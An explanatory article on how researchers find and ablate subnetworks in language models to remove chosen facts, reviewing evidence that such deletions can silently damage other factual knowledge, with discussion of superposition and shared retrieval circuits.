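# Side effects of removing subnetworks from language models: lost factual and ethical knowledge, offensive output and misinformation

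## What is a subnetwork, and why might removing one be risky?

A subnetwork is a subset of a neural network's parts. In a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, those parts are weights (numbers learned during training) and the larger units they form. Researchers can search for the subnetwork a model relies on for one kind of knowledge and switch it off, so that the model loses that knowledge but keeps most of its other abilities. However, removing the subnetwork may also remove facts that users depend on, or whatever kept the model from producing insults and slurs.

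### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "A cafe is a type of ...", a decent model puts a fair amount of probability on "restaurant" and almost none on "volcano". The model's weights determine these probabilities. A small model has about a hundred million weights, a large one has hundreds of billions or more, and a weight seldom means anything on its own.

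Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every word in the text, adds to the numbers in each list, and passes the results to the next layer. *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes a layer as mainly a group of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network.

Attention heads carry information from one word to another. In the cafe sentence, a head can carry information about "cafe" to the end of the sentence, where the model produces an answer. Researchers can recognise what some heads do. For example, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) describes "induction heads", which find similar earlier tokens and copy from them.

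The feed-forward network then works on each word's list separately. Its units are neurons, and about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights belong to them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the exact definition. The layer multiplies the incoming list x by a table of weights W₁, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outcome by a second table W₂. Neuron j is column j of W₁, and its activation a_j is the number that comes out at that position. If v_j stands for row j of W₂, the output of the whole network is a plain sum:

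output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + ...

A neuron's column in W₁ determines which patterns in the text activate it, such as mentions of a time of day, and its row in W₂ determines how it then shifts the model's prediction of the next word. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of experiment, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and each neuron has about 1,500 weights.

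### Switching parts off

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight or neuron, that marks which to switch off (0) and which to keep (1). It is applied by multiplication, so weights of 0.7, −1.2, 0.3 and 2.1 under the mask 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0.7, 0, 0.3 and 2.1.

Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its weights or its activation to zero. In the sum above, setting a₂ to zero deletes the term a₂v₂ and leaves the other terms in that layer unchanged. But it deletes that term for every text the model reads. This is risky because researchers choose a neuron for what it does on one topic, and ablating it also removes everything it did on other topics.

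Pruning is the broader term for deleting weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers, either to shrink a model or to remove a behaviour.

To assess the effect of removing a subnetwork, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text or an answer. For a one-word answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the right word. In an invented example, a model gives "restaurant" a probability of 0.02 after "A cafe is a type of ...", so its perplexity on that answer is 50. If removing a subnetwork lowers the probability to 0.002, the perplexity rises to 500. Over many answers, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities before converting back to perplexity, so that one very bad answer does not dominate the result.

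Someone removing a subnetwork wants perplexity to rise on the target, say from 50 to 500, and to stay the same on a control set, meaning data on which the edited model should behave as before, such as "A casserole is a kind of ... dish". But perplexity doesn't show where the lost probability went. The edited model could reach the same 500 by spreading probability over thousands of words or by confidently stating that a cafe is a type of drink.

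### Why anyone removes components

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list regulatory duties to delete data, disputes over copyright and licensing, and safety or product policies as reasons to remove information from a model. Models memorise some of their training text, including private details and copyrighted passages. A developer who has to remove such text could in principle retrain the model from scratch without it, but this is usually too expensive. *FAME* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that retraining can take more than 100,000 times as much computation as unlearning methods.

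Other developers want to change how a model behaves. They may want, for example, to stop it from repeating stereotypes or producing toxic text, or to make it unable to help with a weapon. Much pruning is done only to make a model smaller, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Engineers then delete whatever they can without hurting the scores they care about.

### The warning

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) state the worry about side effects particularly clearly in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, a paper from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. They developed a way to find small sets of weights or neurons in GPT-2 models whose removal suppresses chosen facts. They first released the work in 2023 and published it at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in November 2024.

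In a short ethics statement in the published version, Bayazit and colleagues suggest that their technique could help reduce bias in models. But they warn that finding subnetworks "may also inadvertently lead to the elimination of critical ethical or factual knowledge", and that the resulting model could produce offensive content and misinformation. They call for caution before applying the technique to models in "essential applications", and cite a deliberate attack that works by editing subnetworks.

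The paper did not test this warning. Its experiments measured perplexity on other facts and on ordinary English text, and accuracy on a common-sense quiz, but not whether the edited models became more offensive or stated more falsehoods. GPT-2 would also have been an odd choice for testing the loss of ethical knowledge, since OpenAI never trained it to refuse harmful requests the way developers now train chatbots. The warning is still a reasonable guess by people who know the method well, but it needs evidence from elsewhere.

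Bayazit and colleagues target relations between two things, in the form (cafe, is a, restaurant). They count a relation as suppressed when the model's perplexity on the last term goes up. They don't define the broader terms "factual knowledge" or "ethical knowledge".

Factual knowledge can be defined as what a model can state correctly about the world without being given a source. Ethical knowledge is harder to define. Here it means whatever lets a model recognise offensive, biased or harmful content and avoid producing it, which can only be measured through the model's behaviour. Defining both by performance avoids a dispute about what the weights contain. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that feed-forward weights store complex patterns that do not amount to "knowledge", and that explaining how models produce facts also requires looking at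 attention and the layer structure. Even if this is right, a model that used to name the capital of Peru correctly and now gets it wrong has lost factual knowledge in the sense used here.

### Four claims in one

The warning runs several claims together, and researchers can test them one at a time:

1. The components that researchers pick out for deletion carry more than the target knowledge.
2. Deleting them makes the model lose other knowledge, factual or ethical.
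3. The loss shows in what the model writes, as offensive text or false statements.
4. The tests that developers ordinarily run after an edit do not catch the damage.

The claim about testing is the only one not stated in the ethics statement. But "inadvertently" is hard to make sense of without it, because a developer who notices the damage can decline to use the edited model.

Removing a subnetwork may not lead to harm. Even if a model uses the same neurons for two subjects, it may have enough spare capacity elsewhere to cover the loss. If it does lose a fact, it may say that it doesn't know. If it does go wrong, the errors may be so bad that they show up in the first test.

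The easiest of these claims to believe is that components carry more than what their removal targets. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) ranks the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to a topic, then sets to zero the top neurons that together account for about half of the topic's weight. The paper calls this method blunt because it also removes part of every other topic that draws heavily on the same neurons. Finer methods seem to help. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) finds ablating single weights "dramatically better" than ablating whole neurons, as one would expect if a neuron's roughly 1,500 weights serve several purposes.

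Researchers can also be mistaken about what a component does. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a test on 20 factual prompts. For each prompt, an established method had identified a set of "knowledge neurons" as responsible for the answer, so zeroing them should have made the right answer less likely. Instead, the right answer's probability rose in 17 cases, by as much as 24.3 percentage points, barely changed in two, and fell in one. In most cases, then, deleting those neurons to remove the fact would have removed something else. The test was small, however, and covered only one method of choosing neurons.

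If a model does lose other knowledge, whether it then states falsehoods depends on what replaces that knowledge. *Archetypal contexts* found that after a pattern was silenced, its models still gave an explanation of the text, but based it on a neighbouring pattern. This is a little worrying, because a fluent answer based on a neighbouring pattern is harder to notice than a missing answer. However, such a substitution does not by itself amount to misinformation, and it has no bearing on offensive output. To become more offensive, a model has to lose either its ability to recognise offensive text or its tendency to avoid it, and a deletion could in principle damage one without damaging the other.

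*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and finds that masking as few as three neurons can wreck a model with billions of weights. In three models with 70 billion weights each, masking the critical neurons reduced scores to zero on seven benchmarks, which covered factual questions, mathematics and programming, among other things. The researchers looked for neurons that the whole model depends on, so the experiment does not show what happens when somebody deletes neurons to remove particular content. If such a deletion did hit one of these critical neurons, the damage would be obvious and nobody would use the model.

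Smaller damage is the greater worry because a broad test can miss it. If a model answers about half of 1,000 general-knowledge questions correctly, and a deletion destroys its knowledge of a subject that five of the questions touch, its score falls by at most half a percentage point. Drawing a different 1,000 questions would typically change the score by more than that, so a hospital that uses the model for that subject could not rely on the test to detect the loss.

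### Three kinds of evidence

Experiments relevant to these claims come from three lines of work, whose results are easy to mix up.

The warning is about content-based deletion, in which researchers choose components for the knowledge or behaviour they seem to carry, switch them off, and look at what else changes. Only this kind of work tests the risk directly. It includes Bayazit and colleagues' own experiments and the neuron and weight ablations in *MUDMAN*.

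Engineers also delete components when they prune a model to make it smaller, but they choose the ones that appear to matter least to its performance, and they usually delete far more than someone removing a subnetwork for its content. If a model makes more factual errors after losing half its weights, the cause may be the amount deleted. Such results show that deleting weights can make a model less accurate or more offensive, but not that removing a small subnetwork for its content does.

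Unlearning by training doesn't remove any part of the network. Researchers train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers, which can change weights throughout the network but often leaves the knowledge in place. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that unlearning methods tend to produce neurons that suppress the target answer while the neurons behind the original knowledge remain intact, and *MUDMAN* likewise concludes that training tends to disable capabilities without removing them. Such a model can also have side effects, but they come from what the training added, whereas an ablated model's side effects come from what is missing.

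The labels in the literature are little help in telling these apart. Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers use "unlearning" for deletion, suppression, editing and refusal, which carry different guarantees. They would reserve the word for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Most researchers use it more loosely, for any change meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge, and some also apply it to content-based deletion. It is safer to classify a study by what it did to the weights than by the term it uses.

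A few methods still fall in between. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes one that selects the neurons most involved in a concept, which make up under 3% of those in a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and under 5% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It then removes a single direction from those neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. Although this leaves the rest of each neuron in place, the method selects neurons by content and removes part of them, so its side effects are much more relevant to the warning than those of further training.

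## How is a subnetwork found and removed, and what else changes?

Bayazit and colleagues find a subnetwork by training a mask while the model's own weights stay frozen. The mask learns which weights to switch off so that the model does badly on a few chosen facts but about as well as before on a control set. The researchers then set those weights to zero. How much else changes depends heavily on what they put in the control set, and in one of their experiments, knowledge outside it suffered badly.

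### The facts to remove and the facts to keep

The target facts come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements. Seven WordNet target sets contain 11 to 19 facts each, on topics such as "location" and "communication", and three ConceptNet sets contain 36 to 40 each, on fruit, the sun and swimming. The researchers build each set by starting from one word and following relations up to three steps away, so the fruit set includes the facts that fruit can be eaten and that champagne is a type of wine. They turn each fact into a sentence with its last word missing, using the wording that gives the model the lowest perplexity.

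The control set contains several thousand other facts from the same databases (the control facts) and ordinary text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers hold back some of each to measure the results.

The control facts also exclude anything that shares a term with a target fact. This keeps the two sets separate, but it leaves no other facts about champagne or wine in the control set. If removing the fruit subnetwork damages other knowledge, these related facts are likely to be affected, and the control figures do not cover them.

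### Training the mask

The mask covers only the upper half of the model's layers. In a trial on GPT-2 small, masking every layer raised perplexity on control facts by 11.8, while masking only the upper half raised it by 0.4. The upper half still has about 42 million weights to choose from, far too many to try every combination.

Instead, Bayazit and colleagues use gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models in the first place. It estimates how the error would change if each adjustable number moved slightly, then moves each number in the direction that helps. An on/off switch cannot move slightly, so each weight i gets an adjustable number lᵢ, from which the procedure computes a score between 0 and 1:

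sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn each time, and the constant τ controls how closely the scores cluster near 0 and 1. If sᵢ is above 0.5, mᵢ is 1 and weight i belongs to the subnetwork. Otherwise mᵢ is 0. The procedure uses the unrounded score sᵢ when it adjusts lᵢ. Because of the random numbers, the procedure tries weights both in and out of the subnetwork, and σ(lᵢ) is the probability that weight i is in.

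A 1 in the mask m marks a weight for removal. Multiplying the model's weights by the reverse mask, m̃ = 1 − m, removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else. If θ is the model's weights and x is a piece of text, then f(x, θ) is the original model's probabilities for the next token and f(x, m̃ ⊙ θ) is the edited model's, where ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its mask entry.

### The loss

The procedure adjusts the mask to lower a single number, the loss, which has four terms:

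L = λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_facts + λ₃ L_text + λ₄ L_size

The λs are weights in the ordinary sense: they set how much each term counts. The first three terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities Q departs from another set P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. D is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

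For target facts, the loss term is L_target = D(U ‖ f(x, m̃ ⊙ θ)), where x is a target fact and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words. If the edited model still gives "restaurant" a probability of 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each, the term is about 0.43. If it gives all four words 0.25, the term is zero. The term is therefore lowest when the model gives every word the same probability, rather than when it prefers a particular wrong answer.

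The loss term for control facts is L_facts = D(f(x, θ) ‖ f(x, m̃ ⊙ θ)), where x is a control fact. It is zero when the edited model gives exactly the same probabilities as the original, so minimizing it preserves the original's mistakes along with its correct answers.

**Ordinary text.** L_text has the same formula, with x taken from WikiText-2.

The **size** term is L_size = (1/|θ|) Σ σ(lᵢ), where |θ| is the number of weights the mask covers and σ(lᵢ) is the probability of removing weight i. This average is the share of weights the mask is expected to remove.

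Bayazit and colleagues set λ₁ to 1.5 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 1. They start λ₄ at 2 and raise it to 3 during the second half of training, which takes 40,000 steps for GPT-2 small. They then look for a saved version of the mask that raises perplexity by more than 35 on the target facts, by less than 5 on control facts and by less than 1 on ordinary text. If no version qualifies, they relax these limits.

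The researchers therefore both trained and selected for low damage to the control set. If they succeed, they show that a deletion can do little damage, but one chosen by another method could still do much more.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The table gives results for GPT-2 small, averaged over topics and three runs with different random seeds. The random rows are for masks that remove the same share of weights or neurons, chosen at random.

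| What was removed | Share removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WordNet: perplexity before removal** | | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Chosen weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Chosen neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| **ConceptNet: perplexity before removal** | | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
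| Chosen weights | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Random weights | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| Chosen neurons | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| Random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

The weight masks damage the model's knowledge of the target facts far more than random deletion does, and its knowledge of the control facts less. This is decent evidence against the view that removing any knowledge must visibly damage the rest. However, the WordNet control figure is based on only 50 held-out facts, all of the form "an X is a Y". The 1.4% of weights removed also amounts to roughly 600,000 weights, which is a lot for a dozen or so facts.

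When masks removed whole neurons instead of individual weights, the results differed by dataset. On WordNet, removing the chosen neurons damaged the model's knowledge of the control facts nearly three times as much as removing random neurons, even though the loss included a term to protect those facts. On ConceptNet, the damage was about equal. Neurons that matter for a dozen facts therefore seem more likely than random neurons to matter for other facts too. Bayazit and colleagues suspect superposition, in which one neuron serves several functions. A weight mask can remove only part of a neuron, and they found no neuron that had lost all its weights to their weight masks.

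The neuron rows also show that damage to ordinary text is a poor guide to damage to factual knowledge. On WordNet, removing the chosen neurons did half as much damage to text as removing random ones, so a developer who looked only at the text column would prefer to remove the chosen neurons, even though this does more harm to factual knowledge.

"Suppressed" here means made less probable, not erased. On the WordNet topics, the logarithm of the right answer's probability fell by 1.1 on average, which makes the right answer about a third as probable as before. The model predicted these facts poorly even before the deletion, when the right word ranked around 45th among its possible answers. Afterwards it ranked around 366th. The results also vary a lot by topic. Perplexity rose by 62 for "building" and by 2,217 for "magnitude", which alone accounts for more than half of the average increase.

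The researchers repeated the experiment with weight masks on three WordNet topics in larger GPT-2 models. Target perplexity rose by 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in large and 536 in XL. They call the effect on the control set negligible, but in XL, the largest model they tried, control-fact perplexity rose by 3.2 from 30.8, about a tenth. Deleting the same number of random weights raised it by only 0.1. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, random deletion harmed other facts more than deleting the chosen weights did. The harm in XL is small, and the evidence is limited to three topics with two seeds each, but the trend is not clearly reassuring. Perplexity on ordinary text was unchanged to one decimal place.

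### How a text check can miss the damage

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks with one term missing from the loss to see what each term contributes. They used GPT-2 small, three topics and two seeds, and always kept the size term because the search stalls without it.

| Terms in the loss | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No control-fact term | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
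| No text term | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
| No target term | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |

The mask trained without the control-fact term removed only 0.2% of the weights, much less than the full method did. Yet perplexity on control facts rose by about 1,700, from 73.2 for WordNet or 172.3 for ConceptNet. Either way, the right word became at least ten times less probable on a typical control fact. The model had lost much of its ability to complete factual sentences of this kind, including thousands that were not meant to be affected.

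Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.2 from 37.7, or about half a percent. A developer who checked only this number would approve the mask and, worse, rate it above the mask from the full method, which raised perplexity by 0.5.

This is partly because text perplexity averages over every word, and most words in a Wikipedia article depend on grammar and the preceding text. If, for example, one word in a thousand depended on recalling a fact of this kind, and the deletion made each of those words ten times less probable, text perplexity would rise only from 37.7 to 37.8.

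The loss also still contained the text term, so the procedure had already searched millions of weights for a combination whose removal preserves the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. Testing the result on more Wikipedia text mostly confirms that the search worked and reveals little about anything the search did not protect. Without the control-fact term to prevent it, the procedure ruined a dozen answers by ruining the answer to every sentence of the same form.

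Nobody would use this stripped-down version in practice, but the full method's loss also has no term that penalises damage to anything outside its control set, such as a model's knowledge of drug doses or its tendency to avoid slurs. Both may well survive, because the loss doesn't reward destroying them either and the size term keeps the deletion small. The experiment shows only that a text check can fail to detect such damage if it occurs.

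Researchers still use perplexity to check for harm to general language ability. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) train a mask for a different purpose, to undo edits that suppress a fact in a model and make it give a different answer. Their mask for GPT-2 XL switches off 10% of the weights in the edited layer and reverses 82% of edits not used in its training, which were made with ROME, a common editing method. They measure perplexity on about 70,000 tokens of WikiText-2. In one case, on Meta's Llama-3.2 with 3 billion weights, the mask raised perplexity from 10.78 to 12.53, which they do not count as substantial damage, so a rise of 0.2 would easily pass their check.

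### Different masks for the same facts

Repeated searches for the same facts find mostly different weights, which suggests that the facts are not stored in one definite place. When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same WordNet topic from three random seeds, only about 3.7% of the weights removed by any of the masks were removed by all three. Masks for three different topics, trained from the same seed, shared about 3.6%, so searches for the same facts overlap hardly any more than searches for different facts. The weights shared by all three masks for the same topic also matter little to that topic. Removing only those weights raised target perplexity by 7.9, compared with 379.1 for a typical single mask.

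Neuron masks overlap far more, at 34 to 44%, but they also remove a larger share of the model, which makes overlap more likely.

Removing every weight selected by any of the three masks took out 3.1% of the weights and raised perplexity on the target knowledge by 1,984, so each mask on its own had left part of that knowledge in place. The combined removal also raised perplexity by 44.9 on control facts and 4.7 on ordinary text, compared with averages of 0.7 and 0.4 for single masks. The paper notes that randomly deleting the same number of weights would harm the control set about as much.

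If someone handles removal requests one at a time, with a separate mask and check for each, the harm could build up without any single check detecting it. The paper reports the same pattern for masks that target three different topics, which is closer to this situation, but its figures are identical to those for the three seeds. That looks like a copying mistake, so the result for different topics needs an independent test.

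The protection probably breaks down so easily because each mask is tuned as a whole. When the researchers put randomly chosen weights back into an edited model, its perplexity on the control set first got worse and recovered only as the model came close to its original state. They attribute this to slight overfitting, meaning that the mask fits its control data too closely. Some weights may be in a mask because removing them offsets harm from other removals, not because they carry the target facts. Choosing which weights to delete can also improve a model at a task. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains masks over the frozen weights of already trained models for this purpose. The experiment without the target term also showed an improvement, with perplexity on control facts falling by 3.2.

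In a related experiment, Bayazit and colleagues found that a subnetwork that can produce the target facts by itself is not the right one to delete. They trained masks to find weights that give the right answers when the other weights covered by the masks are switched off, then removed the weights they found from the full model. Perplexity rose by an average of 154.0 on the target facts, but it also rose by 83.5 on the control facts. The weights that are enough to produce a fact can also be ones the model needs for facts in general.

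### A test with real questions

Users care whether the model answers correctly, but perplexity only measures how probable an answer is. The paper's closest test of correctness uses CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each. The researchers linked 363 of its 1,221 test questions to facts in ConceptNet, trained a mask to remove those facts from GPT-2 small, and then trained the edited model to answer the questions. They did this in three ways, training only a new output layer, a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), or the whole model.

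On the 363 questions, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower on average than for a model with nothing removed. Removing a random mask of the same size lowered it by 0.9 points. With only a new output layer, the drop was 14.4 points, which left the model at about 23%, barely better than guessing. With the other two training methods, it was about 4 points. Removing a neuron mask and then training by either of those two methods did not lower accuracy on these questions, so the model had either kept the knowledge or regained it.

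Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 4.9 points on average, though Bayazit and colleagues describe it as close to the original model's. The 363 targeted questions cannot account for the whole drop. The averages imply a loss of about 3.9 points on the other 858 questions, which the mask did not target, compared with about 1.6 for a random mask. Some of these questions may draw on facts close to the targeted ones, and differences of this size are not far above noise. Still, the loss is a sign of collateral damage that the perplexity figures for control facts do not show.

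The researchers also split the 363 questions into two halves and trained a mask for each. On average, a mask lowered the score on its own half by 3.6 points more than on the other half, so the damage was partly specific to its target. But each mask also lowered the score on the other half, by about 7 points with a new output layer alone. Random masks lowered the scores on the same halves by 8.0 and 2.3 points.

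### What the experiments leave out

All these results come from tests on English text with GPT-2 models of at most 1.5 billion weights. Every target answer is a single token, which rules out most names, dates and explanations. Bayazit and colleagues list the single language and the narrow range of models among the limitations of their study.

On 20 new phrasings of the facts, weight masks still suppressed the targets, and perplexity on the control facts stayed about the same or fell. But GPT-2 small already handled these phrasings poorly before masking, with an average perplexity above 2,000 on the control facts, so there was little knowledge to lose.

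The experiments show that components chosen for their content can also carry other factual knowledge, especially if they are whole neurons, and that a standard check can miss the loss of that knowledge when the components are removed. The experiments did not measure toxicity, ethical judgement or truthfulness in open-ended answers.

### Learned masks in current models

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) have since adapted the method to four much larger chat models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with 7 to 27 billion weights. They mask neurons and attention heads instead of single weights, and they have the narrower aim of removing one fact in one question format. For example, they try to remove a model's ability to give the official language of a country in answer to an open question, but not in a multiple-choice test.

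Their loss also has a target term and a size term, with some changes. The target term lowers the probability of the right answer to chance. In multiple-choice questions, it moves that probability to the wrong options, so the model still chooses an option but gets the answer wrong. Another term requires the selected parts to carry enough information to restore the answer when the researchers blank out the country's name. The protective term covers other facts of the same kind, such as the languages of other countries, and the same fact in other formats. These are much more similar to the target than anything in the GPT-2 control sets.

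On the language facts in OLMo-2 7B, removing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts in the same format, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8%. So masks over whole neurons can be fairly precise in a modern model, which is surprising given the GPT-2 results. Model size, the narrower target or the inclusion of attention heads may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate these. A loss of up to 8% from removing a single fact in a single format still matters to anyone who plans to remove hundreds of facts.

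Elhelo and colleagues give each removal an entanglement score, the average of three quantities: how far the removal fell short of erasing the target, the harm to other facts, and the harm to the same fact in other formats. A score of zero means a perfect removal. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the average was 0.11 for formats in which the model has to produce the answer and 0.21 for formats in which it has to recognise it, such as judging whether a statement is true. The score combines incomplete removal with collateral damage, so 0.21 does not mean a 21% loss elsewhere. The higher score for recognition suggests that a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones is harder to remove cleanly than its ability to state a fact.

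Other work on current models uses learned masks to make the models smaller, not to remove particular content. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) attaches a multiplier to each attention head and each feed-forward unit, then deletes the parts whose multiplier is zero.

Elhelo and colleagues found that removal was less effective and had worse side effects when Gemma-2 9B reasoned step by step, writing out intermediate steps before it answered. They tested the model with questions about which country a landmark is in. Accuracy on the targeted format fell by 12 to 30% with reasoning, compared with 20 to 72% when the model answered directly. To measure side effects, they took, for each fact, the most harmful of the removals aimed at other formats. These removals reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for answers after reasoning.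 They attribute both results to the model using parts that serve several formats when it reasons, which lets it work around the loss of one part but means that damage to more parts can affect it. A developer who tests an edited model only on direct answers could therefore underestimate the damage for people who use it with reasoning switched on.

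## Why would removing one kind of knowledge damage another?

Even unrelated kinds of knowledge can depend on the same parts of a model. The model may store both in the same neurons, or use the same steps to retrieve both. A deletion can also do more harm than planned if developers choose the wrong parts. The same can happen if other parts retain the target knowledge, so that developers have to delete more.

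### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as being about France. Language models seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then a pattern of activations across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns, so deleting neurons to remove one feature can damage others.

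An example with two neurons and three facts shows the problem. Suppose each fact produces a pair of activations, one per neuron. Drawn as arrows, the three pairs have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows to show how two numbers can represent red, green and blue.

| Fact | Both neurons present | First neuron deleted | Second neuron deleted |
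|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) | (−0.5, 0) |

To detect which fact is active, the network calculates a score for each one. It multiplies the first activation by the first number in the fact's arrow, multiplies the second activation by the second number, and adds the results. If only B is active, B scores 1 and A and C each score −0.5. The network then sets negative scores to zero, which leaves only B. This also works when two facts are active, but when all three are, their arrows add up to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once.

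Deleting the first neuron erases A. B and C each lose a quarter of their squared length (0.5² = 0.25), but the network can still tell them apart because their remaining components, 0.87 and −0.87, have opposite signs. This is a fairly good result if the goal is to remove A.

Now suppose they want to remove B. Three quarters of its squared length is in the second neuron, so they delete that one. A is unchanged, but B and C both become (−0.5, 0), and the network can no longer distinguish them. C was not a target, and it may be unrelated to B except that both use the same neurons. B isn't completely gone either, since the network still gives it a weak score of 0.25, the same as C.

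A finer method could subtract only the part of the activations that lies along B's arrow. A and C would then each keep three quarters of their squared length and point in opposite directions, so the network could still distinguish them. Both would still be weakened, though, because their arrows overlap with B's.

In larger networks, the overlap can be much smaller. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the known lower limit. With n arrows in d neurons, the largest overlap between any two arrows is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For three arrows and two neurons, this is 0.5. For a layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, and ten times as many features, it is about 0.017. If the features came close to this limit, removing one feature's exact direction would remove only about 0.03% of another's squared length. But erasing a feature spread evenly over all 3,072 neurons by deleting neurons would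 require deleting the whole layer.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed that superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, arises from ordinary training, but they call it "very unclear" what to conclude about real networks.

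Earlier work cited by Ivanitskiy and colleagues also gives some evidence from language. It found that the list of numbers representing the word "tie" was a mixture of patterns, the main ones to do with clothing and competition records. But *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that the number of features models actually use remains poorly understood, so nobody can calculate how much overlap to expect. Bayazit and colleagues' neuron masks did more damage than their weight masks, which is consistent with superposition but does not prove it.

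If superposition is the cause, removing the target knowledge puts at risk the facts that share neurons with it, which may be about unrelated subjects. A control set of related facts could miss that damage.

### Shared retrieval steps

Facts can also share the steps that turn a question into an answer. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced these steps in GPT-2 medium for sentences such as "The official language of France is". They cut the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers one at a time, and left out those whose loss barely lowered the probability of the right answer. They call what remained a knowledge circuit. It includes two kinds of head whose jobs aren't specific to France. Some carry information about the subject, here France, to the end of the sentence, and others respond to the words that name the relation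 and steer later parts of the model towards languages.

Yao and colleagues built each circuit from one group of facts and tested it on others of the same type, with all other connections cut. For the languages of countries, the circuit ranked the right answer in its top ten for 75% of the new facts, compared with 16% for the full model. Across 14 types of knowledge, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Parts that retrieve some facts of a type can therefore often retrieve others. One exception was the colours of the insides of fruit, where the full model scored 93% and the circuit 13%. Because the circuits ran alone, these tests don't measure what the rest of the model would lose without them.

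Newer models can depend heavily on very few neurons. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. In Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing a single neuron's activation with the one it has for the opposite version of each statement reduced that preference by 53%.

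These neurons helped judge the whole set of statements, not just one subject. Deleting one because it reacts strongly to a particular false claim would probably weaken the model's judgement of other claims too. The models still scored the right verdict above the wrong one on average, so the damage might show only on statements where the two scores were already close.

### Backups

Deleting part of a model often has less effect than expected because other parts seem to compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights, using prompts that required factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. When they replaced one attention layer's output with the output that layer gave on a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the original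 answer and partly made up for the loss.

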